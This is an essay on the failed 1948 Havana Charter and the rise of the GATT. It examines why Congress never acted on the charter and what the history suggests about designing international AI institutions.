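# The failed International Trade Organization as a lesson for international AI institutions

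## The trade charter that never took effect and the agreement that did

Governments that want common rules for artificial intelligence (AI) could found one strong world body now, with a wide remit and real powers over its members. Or they could sign narrow agreements, each on a problem that some governments already want solved, and let those agreements grow. Placing a whole issue under one institution is usually called centralisation. Narrow agreements tend to add up to a regime complex instead, meaning several overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others.

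At Havana in March 1948, 53 governments signed the text of a charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO). The ITO never came into being because the United States never approved the charter. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), an interim tariff agreement of October 1947, governed world trade instead until the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over its rules in 1995. People who prefer narrow agreements for AI can cite this outcome as a precedent, but how far it supports them depends on what the charter contained and where the GATT came from.

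### Why planners wanted a trade organisation

In July 1944 the wartime allies met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and designed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to keep currencies stable and the World Bank to lend for reconstruction and development. Trade barriers could undo the work of both, because a country that cannot sell abroad cannot earn the foreign currency to repay a loan or defend its exchange rate. So the conference, formally the United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference, recommended that governments agree as soon as possible on ways to reduce obstacles to trade and to steady the marketing of staple commodities.

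American officials made the same case a year later, with more alarm. The State Department's *Proposal for a United Nations Conference on Trade and Employment* (1945), a memorandum for the Belgian government, called long-term trade and employment policies essential to the success of the new agencies. Officials feared that without early agreement, governments would meet the post-war emergency with makeshift measures that then became permanent. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to All Diplomatic Officers* (1945), a circular to embassies that November, listed currency, investment, food, agriculture and civil aviation as fields where governments had already laid the groundwork, leaving trade and employment still to be addressed.

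The historian Richard Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, traces the idea to 1916, when the American congressman Cordell Hull proposed a permanent international trade congress. As Secretary of State, Hull later got something more modest, the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, which let the president cut any American duty by up to half in exchange for cuts abroad, one partner at a time. The British did much to bring about the move from these two-country deals to a single multilateral one, because they worried that Washington would otherwise play them off against the Commonwealth. James Meade, an economist in Britain's wartime civil service, drew up the plan for an international commercial union that became the framework for Anglo-American talks in autumn 1943. His plan allowed a moderate amount of imperial preference, the system of lower tariffs within the British Empire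 that Hull especially disliked.

### From the proposals of 1945 to Havana

The United States released its *Proposals for Expansion of World Trade and Employment* on 6 December 1945. Britain endorsed them, and its acceptance was a condition of a $3.75 billion American loan. The UN's Economic and Social Council resolved in February 1946 to call a conference. That September, the State Department's *Suggested charter for International Trade Organization of United Nations* (1946) put the proposals into treaty form.

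Eighteen countries discussed the American draft in London in October and November 1946. India, China, Lebanon, Brazil and Chile wanted the right to protect new industries with import quotas. The American delegation responded by drafting a new chapter on economic development, under which the ITO would judge each country's request. At a second preparatory session, held in Geneva from 10 April to 30 October 1947, the delegates both negotiated tariffs and finished a draft charter. They adopted the draft on 22 August, according to a contemporary notice, *International Trade Organization (Proposed)*.

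The full conference opened in Havana on 21 November 1947. Most of the 56 countries present were poor or classed themselves as underdeveloped, and the talks stalled over their objection to a rule in the Geneva draft that required governments to get the ITO's approval before imposing a quota for development. Clair Wilcox, who helped lead the American delegation, considered adjourning the conference. *The Havana Charter* (Graz, 2016) draws on American archives to show that Washington concluded "a weak Charter was better than none". The Americans then offered the poorer countries a take-it-or-leave-it package of concessions, and the conference reached agreement on that basis. Britain, which had been holding out for exemptions of its own, ended up almost alone.

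### What the charter contained

The resulting charter has 106 articles in nine chapters and is printed in the United Nations' *Final Act and Related Documents* (1948). Chapter I sets out aims that go well beyond trade. They include rising real income, industrial development and the flow of capital for productive investment, as well as lower tariffs.

Chapter II dealt with employment. Each member would "take action designed to achieve and maintain full and productive employment" at home. A member whose persistent payments imbalance was causing difficulties for others would have to make its full contribution to correcting the imbalance. Members would also act against unfair labour conditions as far as feasible. The duties were loose for such large subjects, since the chapter set no numerical target and left each government to choose its own measures.

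The bargaining at Havana is clearest in Chapter III, on development and investment. A government that wanted to protect a young industry with measures that broke the trade rules had to apply to the ITO. If the government had made no tariff promise on the product, the ITO had to consent whenever the case met one of several tests, such as that the industry had grown up since 1939 under abnormal wartime protection. If the ITO missed its deadline, normally ninety days at most, the government could go ahead anyway. Countries in the same region could also set up new preferential tariffs for development, for up to ten years at first. Members had to offer foreign investors reasonable opportunities and adequate security, but each could still decide whether and on what terms to admit future foreign capital, and could set ownership requirements "on just terms" for existing investments.

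Chapter IV, on commercial policy, is the longest. It was based on the most-favoured-nation rule, which required a member that gave any country a tariff advantage to give the same advantage to all members at once. Existing preferences, including those of the British Empire and those between the United States and Cuba, could continue up to a ceiling. Members had to negotiate over tariffs when another member asked, but they negotiated product by product, and no member had to make a concession without an adequate one in return. A second rule, national treatment, subjected imported goods that had cleared customs to the same internal taxes and regulations as domestic goods. The chapter banned quotas in general but allowed them in particular cases, including food shortages, farm programmes that also limited domestic output, and the defence of a country's monetary reserves. A separate article on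 cinema let governments continue to reserve screen time for national films.

Chapter V was about cartels. A member could complain that firms with effective control of an international market were fixing prices, dividing up territories or suppressing technology. The ITO would investigate, hear the firms, publish a report and ask the governments concerned to put things right, but each government would decide for itself what action to take. The drafters defined a "decision" in such a case to mean only that the organisation had reached a conclusion.

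Commodity agreements, the subject of Chapter VI, are deals among governments to control the output, trade or price of a raw material such as wheat or tin. The charter permitted them as an exception, only after a finding that the market would not cure a burdensome surplus or widespread unemployment in time. Importing countries as a group had to hold as many votes as exporting countries, and no agreement could run for more than five years without renewal.

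Chapter VII set up the organisation. Every member had one vote in a Conference, which decided most questions by simple majority. Toye notes that the Americans had come round late to weighted voting and had to give it up. An Executive Board of 18 members, each with one vote, would carry out policy and also decide by majority. Eight seats were for the members "of chief economic importance", which the Conference would identify every three years by a two-thirds vote, with particular regard to their shares of world trade. The Conference would elect the other ten. For the first board, an annex set a formula for the eight seats: the two largest traders in the Americas, the three largest in Europe, and the three most populous countries in the world. Large economies were therefore likely to get a seat, but they had no veto.

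Chapter VIII set out the stages for settling disputes. A member that believed it was losing a benefit under the charter, whether or not anyone had broken a rule, would first consult the other side and could agree to arbitration. The dispute could then go to the Executive Board, and after that to the Conference. If the harm was serious enough, either body could release the injured member from some of its obligations towards the other member. A member could also have the International Court of Justice review a Conference decision, and the ITO had to treat the court's advisory opinion as binding. Members gave up the right to retaliate on their own in breach of the charter. Chapter IX contained general provisions, including a broad exception for national security and a right to leave after three years.

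An agreement's breadth is the number of states that join it, and its depth is how much it demands of them. The Havana negotiators wanted great breadth, and their charter covered a very wide range of subjects. Its depth varied by chapter. The obligations on tariffs and quotas were firm but allowed many exceptions, while those on employment and cartels were closer to a duty to consult and report. The complaint that the charter asked too much could therefore mean that it covered too many subjects or that its obligations were too strict, and these two problems call for different remedies.

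### How many governments signed

Sources give the number of signatories as either 53 or 56. The correct number is 53, the count of governments on the signature pages of the Final Act. *International Trade Organization*, a summary in the journal *International Organization*, explains the other figure: 56 nations were eligible to sign, but Argentina and Poland abstained, and Turkey's delegation was still waiting for instructions. Graz refers to the United States and "all the other 53 signatory states", which makes 54, one too many.

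Signing the charter authenticated the text and committed each delegation to submit it to its government, but did not bind the government to its terms. The charter would take effect sixty days after 27 governments, a majority of the signatories, had formally accepted it. After a year, twenty acceptances would be enough. If the charter had still not taken effect by 30 September 1949, the governments that had accepted it would confer on whether to go ahead. According to the treaty record for the United Nations' *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization*, no government ever deposited an acceptance.

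### Where the GATT came from

Twenty-three countries signed the Final Act of the GATT in Geneva on 30 October 1947, three weeks before the Havana conference opened and three years before Washington gave up on the ITO. Trade officials therefore could not have salvaged the GATT from the failed charter.

According to Santana's reconstruction from the records in *More GATT Negotiating History* (2017), the separate agreement arose because a group of negotiators worried that tariff cuts would have to wait until the whole charter was finished and in force. They planned to have pairs of countries bargain over tariffs and then extend the best treatment that any party had won to all the others. If Canada persuaded France to lower its duty on apples, for example, the lower duty would apply to Brazil's apples too. But the cut would be worth little if France could then impose a quota on apples. The negotiators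 therefore needed rules to protect the tariff cuts, and the quickest way to get them was to copy them from the draft charter that the same delegations were writing.

The memorandum to President Truman in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1947, General; The United Nations* (1947) describes the three parts of the resulting agreement, the GATT. Part I contained the tariff schedules and the most-favoured-nation rule. Part II reproduced many of the draft charter's commercial-policy provisions. Part III covered matters such as amendment and entry into force, and allowed the charter's provisions to replace Part II once the charter was ready. American officials presumed that this would happen.

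When the UN secretariat asked governments in June 1947 what they would need to do to bring the agreement into force, most replied that their legislatures would have to ratify it. The Dutch wondered why they should submit nearly the same rules to parliament twice. Governments got round this problem by applying the agreement provisionally, that is, before or without its full entry into force. Under a separate protocol, countries would apply Parts I and III from 1 January 1948, and Part II "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". Any country could withdraw on sixty days' notice. Belgium, Canada, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States signed the protocol on 30 October, and others followed. This let Truman proceed by executive agreement, an international agreement that, unlike a treaty, does not require a two-thirds Senate vote.

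An earlier draft of the GATT provided for an Interim Trade Committee to run the agreement. US Senator Eugene Millikin, a Republican critic, attacked the committee as an attempt to set up a provisional ITO without Congress, and the negotiators removed it. The GATT therefore began with no organisation, only meetings of its parties.

The GATT was narrow in subject and in institutions, but it covered a large amount of trade. It combined 106 two-country negotiations among countries that had accounted for about 70 per cent of world trade in 1938, and Truman called it a landmark in a statement kept by the Truman Library (1947). Its negotiators could work quickly and keep the agreement modest because a much bigger negotiation had already supplied the rules, and because they expected a permanent organisation to take over.

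### The argument for starting narrow

The case that people can build on this history for AI has three premises:

1. The Havana Charter failed because its drafters asked too much of governments.
2. The narrower agreement, the GATT, did most of the work that governments had wanted from the ITO, and later grew into an organisation.
3. Governments that set up international AI bodies face conditions similar to those that trade negotiators faced in the 1940s.

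The argument depends on all three claims. If the charter failed for reasons unrelated to its demands, for example, its failure is not a reason to avoid an ambitious AI treaty. If all three claims hold, governments should first agree on a few matters where they can act under powers they already have, and leave a central body for later.

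## Why the charter failed

Congress never voted on the Havana Charter. The bill to approve it sat in a House committee until the Truman administration gave up on it in December 1950. Anyone who blames the charter's ambition therefore has to explain how that ambition kept the bill from reaching a vote.

### From Havana to the House committee

On 1 March 1948, three weeks before the charter was signed, Truman asked Congress to renew the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, the source of his power to cut tariffs. He wrote that the charter would follow "at a later date" (Truman Library, 1948). Republicans then controlled both houses, and a presidential election was due in November. The Democrats won back Congress, but the administration put the North Atlantic Treaty and military aid to its allies ahead of the charter.

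Truman submitted the charter to Congress on 28 April 1949, thirteen months after Havana. His message called it "the most comprehensive international economic agreement in history" and recommended that Congress "authorize" American membership (Truman Library, 1949). He sought approval through an act or joint resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house, rather than as a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate. He had used the treaty route that January for the Charter of the Organization of American States (separate message, Truman Library, 1949).

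*Проблема ратификации Устава Международной торговой организации во внутриполитическом дискурсе США 1948–1950 гг* (Minkova 2025) is a Russian study of the American ratification debate that uses the papers of Truman's aides and allies to trace the bill for joining the ITO. House Joint Resolution 236, introduced in May 1949, would have let the president accept membership and pay American dues, but not accept amendments to the charter without congressional approval. Supporters expected House hearings within weeks. In June William Batt, the industrialist who led a business committee for the ITO, wrote that there would be none that session unless Truman made the matter urgent, which he doubted Truman would do.

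In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson was preparing to testify before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In the State Department's *Draft Statement by the Secretary of State* (1950), he concedes that the charter was "not an emergency measure". The committee was also about to consider a $3.1 billion request for European recovery and another for military assistance. Later that month, Minkova found, so many Democrats were staying away that the committee lacked a quorum, and its chairman, John Kee, turned to less contentious business. On 9 February Acheson told Truman that the ITO's chances were doubtful. Acheson's note of the conversation, the Truman Library's *Meeting with the President* (1950), records that Truman agreed and thought this "even more reason for making the most vigorous efforts".

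The committee scheduled its hearings to open on 19 April 1950. On 27 May a Truman aide, George Elsey, reported that White House and State Department staff had met and agreed that the bill had no hope in the Senate that year, but that they should still push it in the House rather than let it die in committee. Truman telephoned Kee and asked him to move the bill along. Kee answered on 10 August that the committee would go no further without a real prospect of the Senate taking it up.

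In November John O'Gara, a State Department official, advised Acheson that reviving the ITO would end in defeat or long delay. He proposed dropping it and using the administration's influence to renew the tariff act, with authority to set up an organisation under the GATT. Acheson took the proposal to the Cabinet. The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Tuesday, November 21, 1950* (1950) records that the ITO bill "has gotten nowhere in Congress". John Steelman, an assistant to Truman, suggested that Acheson might offer to drop the ITO if members of Congress supported the rest of the trade programme. The State Department announced on 6 December that Truman would not resubmit the charter.

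The bill to approve the ITO charter never reached the House floor, so the common claim that Congress rejected the ITO is inaccurate. Graz reports this history correctly but also writes that Congress "declined to ratify" the charter. Richard Gardner, a historian of Anglo-American economic diplomacy, gave a better-known verdict, quoted on a University of Warwick page titled *International Trade Organization*, that the ITO "did not have a chance to die: it was simply stillborn". The organisation did indeed never begin work, but the description is less apt if he meant that the charter had no chance from the start, because well-informed people in 1949 thought it did.

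### What other governments did while they waited

The Board of Trade's *The Havana Charter for an International Trade Organisation* (1949), a memorandum Britain's trade minister wrote for the Cabinet that May, put the odds fairly strongly in favour of approval by Congress. Britain had made its own acceptance conditional on America's. The minister wanted to submit a resolution approving the charter to Parliament in about a month, before Congress was likely to vote, but delay the debate until American acceptance was certain. If Congress then refused, it would bear "the full onus of killing" the project. Britain also had reason to want the charter because its rules on discrimination were looser than those Britain had accepted with the American loan of 1945.

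Liberia and Australia went further than Britain. Liberia accepted the charter unconditionally, and Australia ratified it on condition that the United States and Britain put it into effect, according to *International Trade Organization*, a 1949 notice in the journal *International Organization*. No government deposited a formal acceptance with the United Nations, which is the only sense in which Minkova is right that no country ratified. Canada was expected to submit the charter to its parliament soon. The Board of Trade had little doubt that the other eighteen acceptances needed would follow once the United States and Britain had joined.

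Britain, Australia and Canada held back because they were waiting for the United States, not because they objected to the charter's demands. The charter's deadline of 30 September 1949 passed more than six months before the House hearings began.

### Opponents on both sides

The economist William Diebold gave the standard explanation in *The End of the ITO* (1952). He argued that an alliance of protectionists and free-trade "perfectionists" defeated the charter. The protectionists disliked it because it would lower trade barriers, and the perfectionists because it contained so many exceptions that let countries keep them. Toye thinks this account still holds, with some refinement.

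Minkova found plenty of evidence for both camps. Harold Knutson, a Republican congressman from Minnesota, warned in 1947 that if the State Department cut a tariff and the cut hurt a "vital industry", Congress would promptly raise it again. That June, during the Geneva tariff talks, Truman had to veto a bill to protect American wool growers. Wool made up less than a thousandth of national income, but sheep-raising states had enough votes in Congress to make those votes worth trading for.

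The business groups that opposed the charter mostly said they wanted freer trade. In April 1948 a committee of the US Chamber of Commerce reported that an ITO could be very useful, but that the Havana text was less satisfactory than the London or Geneva drafts. It advised the government to reject the charter and reopen negotiations. The National Foreign Trade Council, which represented exporters and investors, decided in March 1949 to oppose the charter because its exceptions and reservations cancelled out its commitments. Philip Cortney, who ran the perfume company Coty, wrote to Will Clayton, the chief American negotiator at Havana, that no charter would be better than this one. A free-trade critic's 1949 essay, listed in the Mises Institute's *Studies in Economic Nationalism*, was titled "How the U.S. Lost the I.T.O. Conferences".

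Toye adds that critics such as the National Association of Manufacturers thought some kind of trade organisation was desirable, but believed the ITO would do more harm than good.

The defection of businesses that normally backed freer trade probably hurt the charter more than the protectionists' hostility did. Protectionists also opposed the president's tariff-cutting powers, yet Congress renewed those powers in September 1949. In his statement on that law (Truman Library, 1949), Truman asked for "prompt action" on the charter, which was still pending. Congress was therefore willing to let him keep cutting tariffs even though it would not act on the charter.

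The administration had an answer to the charter's critics but could not use it in public. In May 1948 Clair Wilcox, Clayton's deputy, told a private meeting of advisers that the charter was "very one-sided" in America's favour. He argued that it would restrain other countries from doing things they wanted to do but the United States had no intention of doing. As Toye points out, the other governments still had to approve the charter, and would do so only if they believed they had got a good deal.

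### Timing and sponsorship

Delay hurt the charter even before there was a text to submit. Knorr (1948), in *The Bretton Woods Institutions in Transition*, observed that the ITO negotiations began only after the war, in conditions American planners had not foreseen. Countries were poorer than expected, governments were planning more of their economies, and most industrial societies were preoccupied with full employment. These conditions made governments want more freedom to restrict imports, so late negotiations tended to produce more exceptions. By the end of 1949, the bill's supporters also faced an American recession and the cost of aid to Europe.

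The Korean War explains at most part of the charter's failure, because the bill was already failing when the war began on 25 June 1950. The administration's own staff had given up on Senate approval four weeks earlier. Toye writes that the outbreak of war sealed the ITO's fate because Congress had to turn to emergency business. The war may have ended the bill's remaining chances, but earlier Cold War commitments, above all the North Atlantic Treaty and aid to Europe, did more damage by taking up the time of the officials and legislators whom the charter needed. Diebold warned in 1994 against overstating even this effect. He argued that Moscow's absence made approval easier, since Soviet membership would have given Congress another reason to resist.

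Other writers, including Ivan Trofimov in 2012, stress weak political sponsorship. The political scientist David Deese, in a book reviewed by E-International Relations, similarly blames a failure of American "structural leadership". Some evidence supports this view. Clayton and the charter's other champions left the State Department after Havana, and Acheson did not share Clayton's conviction. The first executive whom supporters asked to lead the business campaign declined because he did not believe in it enough. Batt's committee had raised less than $23,000 by mid-June 1949, though it grew to 138 members by September. Truman mentioned the ITO in only one major speech that summer, by Minkova's count.

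But politicians also go quiet about a bill they expect to lose, so the opposition probably caused some of this weakness. Toye doubts that better publicity would have changed the outcome. The committee's failure to reach a quorum in January 1950 is better evidence for the sponsorship explanation, because staying away from a committee shows indifference more than hostility. If the president had treated the charter as urgent in mid-1949, when the British still thought it likely to pass, it might at least have got a vote.

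The GATT made it easier to give up on the charter. Its tariff cuts were already in force, and O'Gara told Acheson that its 33 members had the same basic trade rules that the charter would have given them. Minkova concludes that Truman would have found it much harder to abandon the ITO if the GATT had not existed. The GATT explains his decision to do so in December 1950 better than it explains the earlier stalemate in Congress. Little evidence suggests that members of Congress held back because they were satisfied with the GATT, and some of the charter's critics, such as Senator Millikin, disliked the GATT as well.

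Acheson explained the decision to American embassies in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950). The government wanted "programs with best chance of early results" and would ask Congress to strengthen the GATT with a small, flexible organisation. Diplomats could add that it was undesirable to launch large new international organisations "at this time", and that the work of other bodies had made parts of the charter unnecessary. This is the most direct official support for the view that the ITO was too big. But it is a public justification for a retreat, written after Acheson had concluded that he lacked the votes, and it gives timing as much weight as size.

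### What the United States had approved in 1945

In 1945, five years earlier, the United States had joined three international organisations within months of each other. The Senate consented to the United Nations Charter, and Congress passed an act accepting membership of the IMF and the World Bank. The UN Charter covered more subjects than the Havana Charter. The IMF had a narrower remit but a strict rule that a member needed its agreement to move its exchange rate more than 10% from the initial value. Neither the UN's wide remit nor the IMF's strict rule was enough to stop Congress from approving membership.

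Congress had asked for something like the ITO. Its act on the IMF and the World Bank, quoted in Acheson (1949), *Memorandum for the President from the Secretary of State*, made it American policy to seek further agreement "as soon as possible" on reducing obstacles to trade. Negotiators took until March 1948 to produce that agreement, and Truman took another year to submit it to Congress. The comparison with the IMF and the World Bank therefore favours timing over scope as the explanation for the charter's failure.

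US approval of the IMF, the World Bank and the UN in 1945 does not prove that a trade charter would have passed then, because the organisations differed in other ways. Votes in the IMF and the World Bank depended largely on how much each member paid in, and the United States had a veto in the UN Security Council. In the ITO it would have had one vote, like every other member. Trade rules also threaten industries in particular districts more visibly than exchange-rate rules usually do. Nobody put a full trade charter to Congress in 1945, so its chances then are a guess. Even the organisations that won approval did not necessarily succeed. Kindleberger (1951) judged in *Bretton Woods Reappraised* that "by the unfair test of maximum hopes" the IMF and the World Bank had clearly failed too.

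### Which kind of ambition did the damage

"Ambition" can mean that the charter covered too many subjects, that its duties were too strict, or that its drafters made too many concessions to win over so many countries. The evidence against each varies greatly in strength.

Strictness is the least supported explanation for the charter's failure. Acheson told Truman in a memorandum that full compliance would require relatively few changes in American law. The ITO could not order a member to take any specific action, with one exception concerning discriminatory import restrictions. The business critics, whose support the administration most needed, complained that the charter bound other countries too loosely, although protectionists did warn of a "superstate" that would override American sovereignty.

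The charter lost some support because it covered so much. William Baldwin, a public relations adviser, told Clayton in December 1948 that it was so long and complex that people on both sides argued about it emotionally. The investment provisions show the loss of support most clearly. American firms had asked for rules to protect their foreign investments, but the negotiators could only get clauses so weak that the firms feared they would end up with less protection than before. In June 1949 the Committee for Economic Development, a policy group led by business executives, recommended that Congress approve the charter if the investment provisions were removed.

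Concessions did the most to defeat the charter. In its report, the Chamber of Commerce objected to the Havana text's concessions to state planning and control. The range of subjects was not its main objection, since it preferred the London and Geneva drafts, which already dealt with employment, cartels, commodities and development. The perfectionists attacked exceptions like the development quotas and regional preferences that Clayton's delegation had accepted to get an agreement at Havana.

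The first premise is therefore only partly right. The drafters tried to include too many countries with conflicting aims, so they asked too little of governments to satisfy the Americans who wanted freer trade. Cutting whole chapters would have answered some objections, but not this one. A charter strict enough for the Chamber of Commerce would probably have lost the support of many of the poorer countries that made up most of the Havana conference.

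## How the provisional agreement worked and what it left out

The GATT did not have to satisfy either group, because Truman could bring the United States into it without a vote in Congress, and more than half of the governments that bargained at Havana had no part in writing it. This explains how the GATT got started. The second premise is the larger claim that it went on to do most of what governments had wanted the ITO to do.

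### Tariff cuts without a vote in Congress

The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act let a president put agreed tariff cuts into effect by proclamation. Truman used it both to negotiate the GATT and to apply it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Address Tariff Barriers in Trade Agreements*.

Congress tolerated this without endorsing it. When it renewed the president's tariff powers in 1951, it added a clause saying that the renewal did not "determine or indicate the approval or disapproval by the Congress" of the GATT (U.S. Code, *General Agreement on Tariff and Trade unaffected*, 1951). It repeated the disclaimer in the 1955 renewal (U.S. Code, *Foreign trade agreements*) and again in 1958.

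The disclaimers caused a grievance that lasted for decades. The Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Analysis of Certain Issues Raised by the General Agreement* (1970) complained that officials treated the GATT as "the law" whenever Congress considered protecting an industry, although Congress had never approved the agreement.

### Old laws, borrowed staff and weak panels

The WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement* describes how the exemption for existing laws worked. For the original parties, it covered only laws that were in force on 30 October 1947 and were mandatory, meaning that officials had no power to change their requirements. In 1949, for example, a working party found that Brazil was taxing imports more heavily than domestic goods, which GATT rules prohibited. But a Brazilian law of 1945 required the taxes, so Brazil could keep them for as long as it applied the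 agreement provisionally.

Countries that joined later got the same exemption for their own older laws. Members discussed several times whether to apply the GATT definitively, but never did. In 1989 a panel examining Norway's limits on apple and pear imports declined to extend the exemption beyond its original purpose, which was to cover a short wait for the ITO charter.

The GATT's secretariat also came from the failed project. The Havana conference had created an interim commission to prepare for the ITO's first session, and this commission became the GATT secretariat. It still served as the secretariat in 1994, according to the United Nations' *Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization*. *The International Trade Organization and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, in the UN's yearbook for 1960, still listed the ITO itself as "Not yet established".

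Settling a dispute required consent at two points. For most of the GATT's history, a government accused of breaking the rules had to agree before a panel could hear the case. The panel's report then gained legal force only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing side could block it. In *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity*, Goldstein and Sykes (2025) estimate that members adopted roughly three-quarters of the reports. They authorised retaliation only once. The adoption rate probably overstates how well the system worked, since a government that expected to lose could refuse a panel. Still, Goldstein and Sykes argue that the GATT lasted because members thought most of its rules were in their own interest.

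### Membership, tariffs and the length of rounds

The 23 countries at Geneva in 1947, which Brookings (2009) lists, included Brazil, China and India as well as the main Western economies. By 1955 the GATT had 34 members with nearly four-fifths of world trade. Counting territories that came in through a colonial power, it covered 50 countries by 1960 and 112 by 1990, according to Rose (2003), in *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?*

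Members cut tariffs in negotiating rounds. A country usually negotiated its tariff on a product with the principal supplier, the country that sold it the most of that product, and each side expected something in return. The most-favoured-nation rule then extended the lower duty to all other members. Governments could also "bind" a duty, promising not to raise it.

Rounds became much longer as the membership and agenda grew. By one count, the 1947 round took 8 months among 19 countries and cut tariffs by 26 per cent, while the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994 took 91 months among 125 countries and cut them by 38 per cent. Some writers on AI governance use these figures to argue for small groups, but short, narrow negotiations did not always produce large cuts. The four rounds held between 1949 and 1961 took only 5 to 11 months each and dealt mainly with tariffs, yet each cut them by only 3 or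 4 per cent. The Uruguay Round also produced agreements on services, intellectual property, farming and disputes, which the tariff figures do not measure.

Bown and Irwin (2015) explain in *The GATT's Starting Point* that the 26 per cent figure comes from American concessions alone and leaves out farm tariffs. With farm goods included, the American cut was 21 per cent. Other countries probably cut less, because the United States is thought to have made the most generous offers.

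Bown and Irwin also estimated that the average tariff in 1947 was about 22 per cent, not the 40 per cent given in many accounts. They traced the 40 per cent figure to a 1987 World Bank report that gave no source. For their own estimate, they started with the average for the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Economic Community just before the round that began in 1964, which was about 14 per cent, and reversed the cuts from each earlier round. Because they applied the large American cuts to every country, their estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Average tariffs fell below 5 per cent after the Uruguay Round, so the GATT years did see a large decline, but most of it came later than the 40 per cent figure implies.

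Part of the fall in American tariffs came from two-country deals made before the GATT. On goods whose duties changed through negotiation, the average American rate was 48 per cent under the tariff law of 1930. It fell to 32 per cent by 1947 through these deals, and to 25 per cent after the first GATT round. Inflation lowered the burden further, because many duties were fixed sums per item, which shrank relative to rising prices.

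Bown and Irwin found that between 1947 and 1950 average tariffs fell by 26 to 31 per cent in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, but found no similar fall among other countries. Even these cuts may have done little for trade at first, because many governments still used import quotas and controls on foreign currency, and European currencies were not fully convertible into dollars until 1958.

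The GATT also helped reduce import quotas, though how much is hard to say. Eisenhower (1955), in *Special Message to the Congress on United States Membership*, reported that ten Western European countries had removed quotas on about 60 per cent of their dollar imports since 1953. He said that persuading them to do so would have been harder without the agreement. But he was asking Congress to support the GATT, and he acknowledged that those countries' finances had also improved.

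### Did membership increase trade?

World trade grew quickly after 1948, but it might have done so anyway as countries became richer. Rose's study, which he published in a shorter version in 2004, tried to separate the two. He used a gravity model, a standard statistical tool that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. He added other influences, such as a shared language, border or colonial history, and then checked whether membership explained any of the trade that was left over. In simplified form, his equation was:

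log of trade = other influences + a × (both countries are members) + b × (only one is a member) + error

If the GATT increased trade among its members, *a* should be positive. Rose had almost a quarter of a million observations, covering 178 countries and territories from 1948 to 1999. He found both *a* and *b* were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Trade did rise after countries joined, but the increase disappeared once he accounted for the other influences. Using the same method, he found that trade preferences from rich countries to poor ones were associated with 136 per cent more trade, so the method could detect an effect.

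Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007), in *Institutions in International Relations*, objected that Rose had counted many participants in the GATT as outsiders. Most colonies of GATT members had the agreement's rights and duties, and after independence many kept them for years without formally joining. Japan and others also took part provisionally before they became full members. Treating such countries as outsiders means comparing members partly with other participants, which is likely to hide the agreement's effect on trade. Using data from 1946 to 2004, Goldstein and colleagues counted everyone who had the rights and duties as a participant, and found that the GATT and WTO had substantially increased trade.

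Other economists found real but uneven gains. In *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly But Unevenly*, Subramanian and Wei put the increase in world trade at about 120 per cent. The gains went to industrial countries, which had bargained more actively. Developing countries gained little, as did trade in farm goods and textiles.

Esteve-Pérez, Gil-Pareja and Llorca-Vivero (2019), in *Does the GATT/WTO promote trade?*, reviewed the replies to Rose and found that most reported a positive effect. Their own study, which covered more than 200 countries and territories from 1948 to 2013, supported Rose. When they controlled for fixed features of each pair of countries and for each country's circumstances in each year, the membership effect disappeared, but regional trade agreements and currency unions still had one. This method gives most weight to large trade flows, however, and when they measured shares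 of trade instead of totals, they found signs of a benefit for small countries.

Larch, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership*, reached the opposite result by adding sales within each country to the data. As they explain in a VoxEU column, this lets a study detect firms switching from selling at home to selling abroad. They estimated that membership raised trade between members by 140 per cent and trade with non-members by 72 per cent. The increase in trade with non-members would help explain the earlier null results, because comparing members with non-members would miss part of the gain. Two of the four authors work at the WTO, but the larger limitation here is that their data begin in 1980 and so provide little evidence about the GATT's first three decades.

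On balance, the evidence suggests that the GATT had some positive effect, but the estimated size depends heavily on the method used. These studies compare countries inside and outside the GATT, so they cannot show whether the ITO would have done better.

### What the GATT left out

The GATT had no rules of its own on cartels or employment. When the Havana Charter failed, governments lost a place to bring complaints about cartels and a promise to consult about unemployment. They lost no strict obligations, because the Charter's duties on both subjects were loose.

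Farming was a bigger gap. The GATT allowed quotas to protect some farm programmes and tolerated export subsidies for primary products. In 1955 the United States obtained a waiver that let it restrict imports of any farm product covered by a government programme. The Havana Charter also had an exception for farm quotas, so an ITO might have faced the same pressure. In the 1960s members also agreed to special limits on the cotton trade, which they later extended to other fibres. They did not agree to phase out the textile limits and bring farming under fuller rules until the Uruguay Round.

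Developing countries had particular reason to complain, because a small exporter was seldom anyone's principal supplier and had little to offer in exchange for a tariff cut. In the 1960s members added a part to the GATT that excused poorer countries from matching the concessions of richer ones. Critics have argued ever since over whether this was a victory for poorer countries or a way of leaving them out of serious bargaining. The Havana Charter had offered them more, but doing so lost it support from American business.

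Members could also refuse to apply the agreement to a newcomer. When Japan joined in 1955, 14 members refused, as Goldstein and colleagues record, and colonial powers extended the refusal to their territories. More than 60 countries used this kind of refusal at some point. Regional blocs weakened equal treatment further. The Senate Finance Committee's staff noted in 1970 that members had never settled whether the treaty creating the European Economic Community complied with the GATT.

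These exceptions left gaps in the GATT, but they also gave governments flexibility, which made it easier to join and stay. The economist Douglas Irwin, writing for VoxEU, notes that many of the founders had insisted on opt-outs because they did not want to constrain themselves too much.

### The modest organisation that also failed

In 1955 the members tried to set up a permanent organization for the GATT, the Organization for Trade Cooperation (OTC). It would have administered the agreement, helped to arrange negotiations and provided a forum for disputes, but it would have had no power over governments and would not have negotiated tariffs itself. Eisenhower told Congress that American negotiators had instructions to reject any function outside trade.

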